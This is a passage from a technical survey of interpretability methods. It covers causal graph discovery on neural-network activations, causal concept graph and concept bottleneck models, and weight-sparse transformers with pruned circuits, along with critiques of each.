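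A penalty on cycles makes a method search for an order among the components. This search is unnecessary for components in different layers, because their layers already give the order, and the method may get it wrong.

Mechanistic Validity's *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery* describes a tool that applies NOTEARS to the activations of attention heads. One could use it to check whether the learned graph for the name task has arrows from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads, as in the circuit found by hand. The site gives no results for the tool. It lists needing no prior knowledge of the architecture as an advantage of the method, but the architecture is already known, and it rules out 11,088 of the 20,592 possible arrows among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small because they lead to the same layer or an earlier one.

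NOTEARS could return any of those impossible arrows, and rescaling a head's activations could reverse an arrow, as changing the units did in the earlier example. CircuitLasso avoids both problems because it doesn't infer the order from the data.

Knowing the order doesn't show that an arrow is real, though. In the earlier refusal example, an early activation $Z$, a later activation $H$ and the refusal $Y$ were equal on every prompt. The layer order rules out an arrow from $Y$ to $H$. But if we predict $Y$ from the other two,

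$$Y=aZ+(1-a)H$$

is exact for every $a$. For $a$ between 0 and 1, the lasso penalty is the same as well. The regression therefore can't tell whether $H$ causes the refusal, or $Z$ does, or both do. A related guide on the same site, Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, sensibly recommends treating a learned graph as a hypothesis and testing it with activation patching.

### Why activations don't fit the usual theory

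The refusal example is an extreme case of a problem that affects all activations. The standard proofs that data can reveal a causal graph assume that each variable has its own independent noise. In a network, the prompt determines every activation, so there is no such noise. The error term in a linear fit is therefore just the nonlinear part of the computation.

Suppose $X$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the network computes $Y=\mathrm{ReLU}(X)$. The best straight-line prediction is $0.5X+0.25$, and its error is

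$$Y-(0.5X+0.25)=\tfrac12|X|-\tfrac14.$$

This error is uncorrelated with $X$, but $X$ determines it completely. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) stresses that the difference between uncorrelated and independent noise is crucial, because one can always find a model with uncorrelated noise. Methods for non-Gaussian data reject an arrow if its errors depend on its input, so they would correctly reject $X\to Y$ here.

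Methods that look for independences can also go wrong when one variable determines another. The PC algorithm, one of the best known, starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the pair becomes independent once other variables are known. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers a chain $X\to Y\to Z$ in which $X$ determines $Y$ exactly. Once we know $X$, learning $Y$ adds nothing about $Z$, so the algorithm deletes the link between $Y$ and $Z$. Once we know $Y$, learning $X$ adds nothing about $Z$ either, so the algorithm also deletes the link between $X$ and $Z$, leaving $Z$ unconnected even though $Y$ causes it.

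*Factored space models* (Garrabrant et al., 2024) states that when some relations between variables are deterministic, there is usually no graph that implies all the independences in the data and no others. The LessWrong post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* applies this to neural networks, where each neuron is a function of the layer below. The paper proposes replacing causal graphs with a model that can represent both random and deterministic relations.

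Researchers have adapted the older algorithms to detect deterministic relations, but according to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), they still leave some edges without a direction. Omitting some features from the graph doesn't solve the problem either. The omitted features look like noise, but this noise isn't independent, because the same prompt affects both the omitted and the included features.

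Yin and colleagues accept all this. They call their error term "linearisation error" and don't rely on any theorem about recovering the true graph. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that transformers aren't linear, but they still describe the arrows in their graphs as causal dependencies.

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that hidden causal variables and their graph can be recovered, up to some remaining ambiguity, when all the relations are linear. The proof requires independent noise terms, at most one of them Gaussian, and data from at least as many different environments as there are variables. For 64 features, that means at least 64 datasets in which the strengths of the causal relations differ enough. Causal Concept Graphs were each learned from one dataset, so the proof doesn't cover them.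 In a neural network, interventions are a simpler way to get the missing variation.

### Learning the features and their graph together

The methods so far fit arrows to features that an autoencoder has already learned. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains the features and arrows together with an adaptive graph sparse autoencoder. Its features also come from a single layer, but its arrows have a different meaning, running from a broad feature to a more specific one.

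For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to mentions of the appellant in a lawsuit. Its three parents respond to appellate phrases, to forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to terms for the parties in a case. All three parents were active in 91% of the places where the appellant feature was active. The appellant feature was active in 99% of the places where all three parents were active, but in at most 38% of the places where any given parent was active.

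The method chooses a whole set of parents $P$ for each child feature $c$. Let $z$ be a feature's strength and $d$ its direction in the layer. The main score measures how closely the parents together reproduce what the child contributes:

$$S(c,P)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|z_cd_c-\sum_{p\in P}z_pd_p\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|z_cd_c\|^2\big]},$$

where the averages cover inputs on which the child is active. Training then repeats the following steps:

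1. Keep a set of parents only if all of them are usually active when the child is, and if the set scores clearly better than its own subsets and other sets of the same size. The child must also add something that its parents don't already represent.
2. Accept the remaining sets one at a time, starting with the highest score. Refuse any set that would close a loop, which means any set with a parent that the child already leads to.
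3. Retrain the autoencoder to fit the graph, move content that belongs to the parents out of the child, and add features where the reconstruction has consistent gaps.
4. Discard the old graph and choose all the parents again. Stop when the features and the graph barely change.

The rule makes every graph exactly acyclic, without a penalty or a threshold for weak loops. It also fits the meaning of the arrows, which connect specific concepts with more general ones. If "appellant" is more specific than "lawsuit" and "lawsuit" is more specific than "law", then "law" can't be more specific than "appellant".

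In an artificial dataset with 24 features and known parents, the method recovered every set of parents and rejected all 32 decoys. The best competing method, which allows only one parent per feature, got 10 of the 24 right. In Gemma, 65% of about 30,700 features had no arrows, and the longest path had eight arrows. Shen and colleagues checked whether each relation in a sample held on new data, whether the child added information, and whether a language model rated the relation as sensible. About 70% passed all three checks, compared with 41% when they ran a similar search on an ordinary autoencoder that had already been trained.

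Shen and colleagues also intervened on Gemma, using features for the first letter of a word. Removing the most relevant feature changed the target score by 3.91 on average, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary autoencoder. This suggests that training with a graph produced more effective features. But they did not change a parent feature to see how its child responds, and a child in the same layer would not respond.

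*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) also learns concepts together with the links between them, but includes delayed links as well as simultaneous ones. Delayed links can represent real influence when a model writes text, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. A feature can therefore affect other features in its own layer, but only in a later forward pass.

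## Networks that predict through a learned graph of concepts

A graph fitted to a trained network's activations can be wrong because training didn't require the network to use it. Researchers can instead build the graph into the network, so that the network computes its answer only by following the graph's arrows. Most such designs extend the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. For a photo of a bird, a bottleneck model first predicts named concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A person can see which concept values led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong, but the training data must include the correct value of every concept.

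In the basic version, every concept has an arrow to the answer, but no arrows connect the concepts to each other. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) warns that this can mislead. If "cough" and "smoker" both point to "lung cancer", a reader might conclude that suppressing a cough lowers the risk of cancer. Correcting one concept also leaves all the others unchanged, even if they were wrong for the same reason.

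*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) introduces models, called Causal CGMs, in which concepts can depend on one another. Despite the similar name, they are unrelated to the Causal Concept Graphs fitted to GPT-2 Medium.

### From an image to a chain of concepts

A Causal CGM treats the concepts and the final answer alike, as $k$ true-or-false variables. For an image $x$, it computes them as follows:

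1. An encoder turns the image into two vectors for each variable, $c_i^+$ for "true" and $c_i^-$ for "false".
2. A small classifier uses these vectors to make a first estimate $v'_i$ between 0 and 1.
3. The network mixes the two vectors in that proportion: $e_i=v'_i\,c_i^+ + (1-v'_i)\,c_i^-$.
4. It predicts each variable from the mixtures of its parents: $v_i=f_i\big(\{A_{ji}\,e_j\}_{j\neq i}\big)$.

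$A_{ji}$ is the strength of the arrow from variable $j$ to variable $i$. If it is zero, $f_i$ receives nothing from $j$.

The first estimates allow training to start before the graph is acyclic. Early in training, two variables may each have an arrow to the other, but every arrow runs from a first estimate to a final prediction, so the computation has no loop. After training, the network keeps the first estimates only for variables without parents. It computes the other variables in graph order, using each parent's final value in step 3.

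With $y$ for the correct values, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(v'=y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda_1\log p\big(v=y\mid do(v'=y),\,x\big)\;+\;\lambda_2\,h(A).$$

The first term trains the first estimates, and the second trains the predictions from parents. The second term replaces the parents' estimates with their correct values, which prepares the network for human corrections. The last term penalises cycles:

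$$h(A)=\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+\tfrac{\beta}{k}A\circ A\big)^k\Big]-k=\sum_{m=1}^{k}\binom{k}{m}\frac{\beta^m}{k^m}\,\mathrm{tr}\big((A\circ A)^m\big).$$

Like the NOTEARS formula, this one sums closed walks and gives long ones very little weight. With $\beta=1$, the value used in the experiments, a cycle through 13 nodes with every weight equal to 1 scores about $4\times10^{-14}$, compared with about $2\times10^{-9}$ in NOTEARS.

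Dominici and colleagues also keep $\lambda_2$ at 1 instead of raising it until the cycles disappear, so the penalty alone doesn't guarantee an acyclic graph. A learned threshold sets weak arrows to zero. If any cycles remain, the program deletes their weakest arrows one at a time until the graph is acyclic. These deletions happen after training, when the network may already have learned to use those arrows. Dominici and colleagues report that the remaining cycles are rare and very weak.

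The experiments add a small reward for concepts that strongly affect other variables. On one dataset, this raised the average effect from 6.9 to 17.5 percentage points. The strength of an arrow therefore partly reflects the reward, so a strong arrow does not necessarily mean that the task required one.

### Accuracy, and what happens after a correction

Dominici and colleagues compared two versions of their model with a black-box network and an ordinary bottleneck model. One version learned its graph during training, and the other used a fixed graph that a causal discovery algorithm had found in the training labels. The table gives the average accuracy over all variables, including the final answer.

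| Dataset | Black box | Bottleneck | Causal CGM, learned graph | Causal CGM, discovered graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmark (synthetic, four variables) | 90.2% | 90.3% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| dSprites (simple drawn shapes) | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CelebA (attributes of celebrity faces) | 79.6% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos of animals and vehicles) | 94.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% | too slow to discover |

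The goal was to stay within about one percentage point of existing models. The learned graph fell 1.3 to 1.9 points short of the black box on three of the four datasets, although it beat the bottleneck model on CIFAR-10. The shortfall is small enough to accept if the graph is useful.

The Checkmark example shows how a correction spreads through the graph. The network learned that $c$ is the opposite of $b$, and that $d$ is true when $a$ and $c$ are both true. Suppose $a$ is true and $b$ is false, but the network predicts that $b$ is true. It then predicts that $c$ and $d$ are false. If a person corrects $b$, the network recomputes $c$ as true and then $d$ as true. An ordinary bottleneck model would leave $c$ wrong. Because the graph has no cycles, one pass is enough, and the correction can't change $b$ again.

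A larger experiment tested this by distorting the inputs to cause mistakes and then correcting some of the concepts. On CelebA, correcting seven concepts raised the Causal CGM's accuracy on the uncorrected variables by about 15 points. The bottleneck model needed corrections to every concept for a similar gain. Three or four corrections to a Causal CGM improved its final answer as much as ten or eleven corrections improved those of the other models.

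However, Dominici and colleagues corrected the concepts in a different order in each model, starting with the worst-predicted concepts in the bottleneck model and with those that had the most descendants in the Causal CGM. On CIFAR-10, the bottleneck model ended up ahead once every concept had been corrected. The researchers attribute this partly to the distorted images, which gave the Causal CGM unusual vectors that a corrected true-or-false value couldn't repair.

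### Different graphs with the same accuracy

The dSprites images follow known rules. A heart on the right is large, a heart at the top is red, and the answer is "yes" if the shape is both large and red. The discovered graph matched these rules. The learned graph included the rule for the answer, but it predicted colour from shape and shape from size, so its arrow between shape and size pointed the wrong way. Its accuracy was still within 0.1 points of the discovered graph's.

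A wrong arrow in the learned graph still affects which concepts the network can revise after a person corrects one. In the data, the size depends on the shape, but if a person corrects the shape in the learned graph, the network can revise the colour but not the size.

On CelebA, "attractive" points to "wearing lipstick" in the learned graph, but the arrow is reversed in the discovered graph. In one of the paper's examples, changing a particular person to "wearing lipstick" also adds "attractive" and "heavy makeup" to the model's prediction, as the discovered graph implies. In the learned graph, this change could not affect "attractive". The two versions have nearly the same accuracy (78.2% and 78.4%), so accuracy is not a reason to prefer either prediction.

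Dominici and colleagues argue that several graphs can be valid accounts of how different networks reach the same predictions, and that retraining on the same data may produce a different graph. They don't claim that the graph describes the world, but it doesn't have to for auditing. If a hiring model has an arrow from "gender" to "income", the arrow is a fact about that model and a possible reason to reject it, but no one can infer from it what would happen to a person's income in the world.

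### Learning a graph to predict better

An earlier method used a causal graph without trying to explain anything. Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar (2020), in *CASTLE*, add graph learning to an ordinary prediction task to reduce overfitting, which is when a network learns accidents of its training data. Alongside the target $Y$, the network has to predict each input column from the other columns and the target:

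$$\frac1N\|Y-f_Y(\tilde X)\|^2+\lambda\Big[\frac1N\|\tilde X-f(\tilde X)\|_F^2+\big(\mathrm{tr}(e^{M\circ M})-d-1\big)^2+\beta\,\|W_1\|_1\Big].$$

Here $\tilde X$ contains the target and the $d$ inputs. The network may not use a variable to predict itself. $M_{kj}$ measures how strongly variable $k$ enters the part of the network that predicts variable $j$, and $W_1$ contains all the input weights. The middle term in the bracket is the squared NOTEARS penalty.

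CASTLE had the best average score on 11 of the 12 prediction tasks in the paper's main comparison, although several margins were much smaller than the variation between runs. It also beat a method that reconstructs every input, including irrelevant ones. But better predictions don't require the correct graph. Kyono and colleagues note that if an effect of $Y$ predicts $Y$ much better than its causes do, CASTLE will use the effect and may learn the wrong DAG. They also standardised all continuous variables, which removes the differences in variance that often help least-squares methods find the right direction for an edge. In their theory, the penalty has less influence as the data grow, so it should help most on small datasets.

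### Wiring a network with a discovered graph

De Felice and colleagues do want a graph that matches the world, and they fix it before training. Greedy equivalence search first finds which variables to connect and leaves some directions open. A language model with access to background documents then directs or deletes each open link, using the most common of ten answers. The researchers compared the results with known graphs:

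| Known graph | Arrows in it | Errors after the search | Errors after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

On Sachs, the search alone produced a graph with as many errors as one with no arrows. The language model corrected ten of those errors, but the graphs in the test are published and well known, so it may have memorized them. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the method would work on a subject where nobody knows the graph.

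Once the graph is fixed, the network computes each variable as a weighted sum of its parents. The weights aren't constant, because a separate small network chooses them for each image:

$$V_i=\sum_{j\in\mathrm{PA}_i}\theta_{ij}(x)\,V_j.$$

This flexibility keeps accuracy high. On chest X-rays, the model detected a collapsed lung with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for a black-box model. But the flexibility also makes accuracy nearly useless for testing whether the graph is correct. De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function, whatever graph it has, and they found similar accuracy with the learned and true graphs.

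A test with coloured digits comes closer to showing a benefit. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green at test time. The search linked colour to whether a digit was odd, and the language model deleted the link. This kept colour out of the last step of the graph-based model, but colour still affected the vectors from its image encoder, which had learned the false association. The model therefore failed at first, as did all the others. Its accuracy reached about 90% only after the researchers gave it the correct digit for each picture, and the other models improved less.

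### Information that bypasses the concept labels

A concept's value can carry information beyond its label, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a bottleneck model gives "top" a probability of 0.91 for shirts and 0.97 for pullovers. A person reads "top" in both cases, but the next layer can use the difference to distinguish the garments.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as

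$$\Lambda=\max(\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{model}}-\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{best}},\,0),$$

where $\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{best}}$ is the best accuracy possible from the true concept labels. They used pictures of clothing with eight concepts that don't distinguish all the garments, so a classifier given the true labels reached only 60%. An ordinary bottleneck model reached 91%. About 31 points of its accuracy must therefore have come from information that the labels don't contain. When the researchers replaced its concept values with correct ones, its accuracy fell towards 60%, so correcting the model made it worse.

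Their own design, CREAM, blocks every connection that a person-supplied graph doesn't allow:

| Connections restricted | Accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts | 90.3% | 30.3 points |
| Between concepts, plus a rule that some exclude each other | 67.6% | 7.6 points |
| From concepts to garments | 57.3% | 0 |

In this test, restricting the last step mattered far more than giving the concepts a structure of their own. A score of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because the measure detects only leakage that raises accuracy above the limit. If the true labels are enough for perfect accuracy, $\Lambda$ is zero by definition.

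The same test raises doubts about the other graph-based designs. With a given graph, a Causal CGM reached 90.7% on the eight-concept data, and the model of De Felice and colleagues reached 92.0%. At least 30 points again came from information other than the concept labels. In a Causal CGM, this extra information can pass through the vectors $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$, which contain details of the image. In the other model, it can pass through the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$. De Felice and colleagues count it as an advantage because it preserves accuracy when concepts are missing, but it also means that the readable path from concept to answer shows only part of how the model reaches its answer.

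This also weakens a fairness result. De Felice and colleagues trained models on a biased hiring rule in which "attractive" affects "should be hired" only through "qualified". When they fixed "qualified", changing "attractive" had no effect on their model's hiring prediction, but it still affected the prediction of an ordinary bottleneck model. Dominici and colleagues got the same result, zero effect, on all four of their datasets. The graph's structure guarantees this result because no open path is left between the two concepts. But the image still influences the weights for "should be hired", so the model could treat attractive faces differently without using the concept "attractive", and a test that changes only that concept's value would miss this.

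CREAM puts the extra information in a separate channel and randomly switches that channel off during training, so that the network learns to rely on the concepts. Adding the channel raised accuracy on the clothing data from 57.1% to 92.4%. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes *Minimal* bottleneck models, which instead train a second predictor to recover each concept's internal representation from the concept alone. A representation full of other details would be hard to recover this way.

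*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts causal effects into the training loss, as interchange intervention training does. The loss pushes the effects of irrelevant concepts towards zero and requires the relevant ones to reproduce the output. It also requires the total effect to be the sum of the separate concepts' effects. This additivity makes explanations simpler, but it doesn't suit a rule like the one for $d$ in Checkmark. If $a$ and $c$ are both false, making only one of them true changes nothing, but making both true changes the answer.

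### The cost of a wrong graph

A bad graph does sometimes lower accuracy, so the image vectors evidently can't always compensate for one. On the clothing data, Kalampalikis and colleagues found that a Causal CGM that learned its own graph reached only 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for one given a graph. With enough concepts to identify every garment, the figures were 67.9% and 90.3%. On CelebA there was almost no difference. The gap of more than 20 points on the clothing data is large, but these numbers come from the designers of a rival model, and results on the eight-concept data varied widely between runs.

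If accuracy stays high, the errors appear in the answers to "what if" questions. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li et al., 2025) studies this problem for causal effects estimated from data. In its example, experts are sure of the arrows $X_1\to X_2$ and $X_3\to X_4\to X_2$, but not of how $X_1$ relates to $X_3$ and $X_4$, so five DAGs fit what they know.

Suppose that in reality $X_1$ also causes $X_3$, that every arrow has weight 1, and that $X_1$ and the noise in $X_3$ each have variance 1. Raising $X_3$ by one unit then raises $X_2$ by 1. An analyst whose graph includes $X_1\to X_3$ adjusts for $X_1$ and gets this answer. One who leaves out the arrow and adjusts only for the parents of $X_3$ gets

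$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_3,X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_3)}=\frac{2+1}{2}=1.5.$$

More data would only make the wrong answer more precise. Padh and colleagues therefore search the plausible DAGs for the smallest and largest estimates and report both, which here would be 1 and 1.5. Their method doesn't apply to concept networks as it stands. A cruder version would be to train several networks with different plausible graphs and trust a "what if" answer only when they all give the same one, which they wouldn't for the lipstick question.

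Requiring a DAG can also force an arbitrary choice of direction for a link. The colours of different parts of a bird's wing tend to go together, but none causes the others. CREAM allows links in both directions between such concepts. It avoids a loop because each concept is computed from the image vectors assigned to its neighbours instead of their predicted values, so the network can still compute everything in one pass. Spreading a correction takes more work, because the program must first work backwards to a vector that would have produced the corrected value, then recompute the other concepts from it.

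## Training a transformer with few connections

The networks in the last section learned or followed a graph whose nodes people had named in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead limited how many connections a transformer may have, and the nodes acquired their meanings during training.

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. One suspected reason neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, in which a network spreads each concept over many neurons that it also uses for other concepts. If every neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept over many neurons uses up connections the model needs elsewhere.

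Limiting connections also helps with misleading weights between features that are never active together, which Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the method's big advantage is a straightforward guarantee against such "interference weights".

### Holding most weights at zero

The OpenAI team trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each ordinary training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if they kept half the weights, a matrix with the entries 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 would become 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. The share of weights kept started at 100% and fell steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

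Training still computes updates for the weights at zero, so a connection can return if its update is large enough. This method fixes the number of arrows exactly, whereas the lasso penalty in CircuitLasso shrinks every weight, and the number of arrows left depends on the data.

Gao and colleagues' sparse models include one dense table, which adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. The sparse weights therefore don't have to memorise common pairs of tokens, and the table is easy to interpret.

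### Pruning the model down to one task

A sparse model still has too many connections to examine at once, so the researchers looked for the part that performs a given task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of Python code.

The nodes are much smaller than attention heads. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each available position, attends most where the key best matches the query, and copies a value from there. Queries, keys and values are lists of numbers, and each number, called a channel, can be a node. The other nodes are single neurons and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a single channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

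The search uses learned masks, like some of the methods for dense models, but each mask covers a node and is either 0 or 1. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda k,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes kept. Each removed node outputs its average activation over the training text. The researchers report the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

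### Nine edges that close a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must also close with one, and likewise for single quotes. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges:

| Edges | From | To | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | residual channels 205 and 207 | neurons 2790 and 863 | give each neuron one kind of quote to detect |
| 3 and 4 | both neurons | residual channel 985 | combine them with the same sign, to detect any opening quote |
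| 5 and 6 | both neurons | residual channel 460 | combine them with opposite signs, to tell double from single |
| 7 | channel 985 | a key channel in head 82 | makes the opening quote easy for the head to find |
| 8 | channel 460 | a value channel in head 82 | supplies the type of quote to copy |
| 9 | that value channel | residual channel 83 | writes the type at the end of the string |

The query at the last position is roughly constant, so the head attends wherever the key is high, which is at the opening quote. It copies the quote type from there, and the output layer turns that into the matching closing quote. Unlike an attribution graph, this graph shows why the head attends to the right token.

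The constant query is a simplification, which Gao and colleagues tested on the whole training distribution. Fixing the query raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the output the query helps produce raised it by 0.000147. They call the first increase small, but it is about 18% of the second. The two neurons and the key and value channels have 41 edges, 32 of which the circuit leaves unexplained.

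### How much smaller the circuits are

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Part of this difference arises because the researchers prune nodes but count edges, and in a dense model almost every pair of nodes that could have an edge does have one. Counting nodes would give a better comparison.

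In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) did this with two-layer models trained on short stories. The three sparse models needed fewer nodes than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models needed fewer nodes, and the difference was smaller.

When Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit from the full model and left everything else in place, performance on the task collapsed. This is encouraging evidence that the sparse models have no complete backup for these tasks. In GPT-2, by contrast, backup heads largely hid the effect of removing the Name Mover Heads.

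When the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made circuits smaller and predictions better. The wider model has more possible places for its connections, and fewer connections per neuron. The models in this comparison had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights.

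### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

This suggests that adding tokens to a nested list could make the model misclassify it. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list has 0.1, so the model can distinguish them. After 20 tokens, with no more opening brackets, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the model should classify it as flat.

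The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the reverse error, in which the sparse model closed a flat list with two brackets. These tests are stronger evidence than a good faithfulness score because the circuit predicted errors on inputs the researchers had not used to find it.

Some circuits are less clear. The team interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The six channels in the main bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

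### Few edges and no cycles are different constraints

Adding the NOTEARS formula to a transformer's training loss would not affect training. The transformer's layers already rule out cycles within a forward pass, so the formula and its gradient would be zero for any weights.

Removing cycles also does little to make a graph readable. The 12-layer transformer from the first section has no cycles, but it has 11,298 direct connections between its components. The sparse models are easier to read because their edges are limited, although this doesn't ensure that each node has one meaning. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues often found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

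A loop can still appear if we draw each residual channel as a single node. In the bracket model, one attention layer writes the average to residual channel 1249, and the next attention layer apparently reads that channel and adds to it, so channel 1249 would have an arrow to itself. Gao and colleagues treat each layer's reads and writes as separate nodes, which turns the loop into a chain.

### Bridges to a dense model

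Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but not enough to make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still list both problems a year later.

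OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the compute that sparse models require: training them more efficiently, or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction using what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a pair of simple maps between the two before every attention layer and every MLP. At location $i$, the encoder $f_i$ turns dense activations into sparse ones, and the decoder $g_i$ does the reverse.

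Besides the ordinary training loss, one term rewards accurate translation. Two others switch models partway through a run:

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y^{d}\,\|\,S_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))\big)+\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y^{d}\,\|\,D_i(g_i(h_i^{s}))\big).$$

Here $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse activations, $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the remaining layers of the sparse and dense models, and $y^d$ is the dense model's normal prediction. The loss is small if switching from either model to the other at any point still gives that prediction. Each run switches only once, because training on every mixture of dense and sparse layers would take too long.

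The researchers can then edit the dense model through the sparse one. They take a double-quoted string, calculate how the sparse model's quote-type channel would change if the quotes were single, and use the bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. This steeply raised the probability of a single quote in a four-layer dense model. Editing a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

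These two edits show that a channel in the sparse model can be used to find a direction that matters in the dense model. They don't show that the dense model computes or uses that direction through the same edges. Training also pushed the sparse model to match this particular dense model, so the result doesn't show how closely a separately trained sparse model would resemble it.

Some evidence that the two kinds of model are similar does not depend on bridges. Both make the bracket mistake, and both predict roughly the same tokens poorly. But models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

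Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited how many neurons can be active instead of how many connections exist. They allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Circuits with a median of 12 neurons could reproduce the model's prediction on a single prompt. They then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. A dense network can therefore behave much like a readable one without having readable neurons, but this doesn't mean that every dense network contains a sparse one.

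### Circuits that pruning invents

Drori's main objection is that pruning can construct a circuit that the sparse model doesn't use. In one test, the correct next word after "when leo went to the woods," was "is", but if the name was a woman's, it was "when". The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

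Pruning can also change what a node does. One node responded to men's names in the full model but to women's names in the pruned one. In another circuit, the full model used attention to find the name, but the pruned version attended equally to every token and still got the right answer.

The clearest failure involved sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The right pronoun matches the first name, but the two people always had different genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used this rule. The full model can't have relied on it, because the model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time when both people had the same gender.

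Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, and concedes that setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did, might have given more faithful circuits. The OpenAI team's removal test still doesn't resolve the objection, because a node can be essential in the full model and play a different role in the pruned one. The team acknowledges that its circuits fail a stricter test, in which the removed nodes take values from other inputs instead of averages.

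Drori's results count against the pruning method but provide little evidence about sparse training itself. A commenter on the post suggests letting an adversary decide which of the unselected nodes to disable, so that a circuit can't depend on disabling a convenient combination of them.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Studying the weights without choosing a task also avoids errors from pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

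To score a rule $f$, they restored the weight only where the rule applies and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

$$\mathrm{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_{\varnothing}-\mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

If the loss is 2.000 for the intact model, 2.010 without the weight, and 2.002 with the weight restored only where the rule applies, recovery is 0.8, because restoring the weight removes 0.008 of the 0.010 increase in loss. Restoring the weight everywhere except where the rule applies should recover little. The score is the smaller of the first recovery and one minus the second. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

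| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new sample of text | Weights that pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

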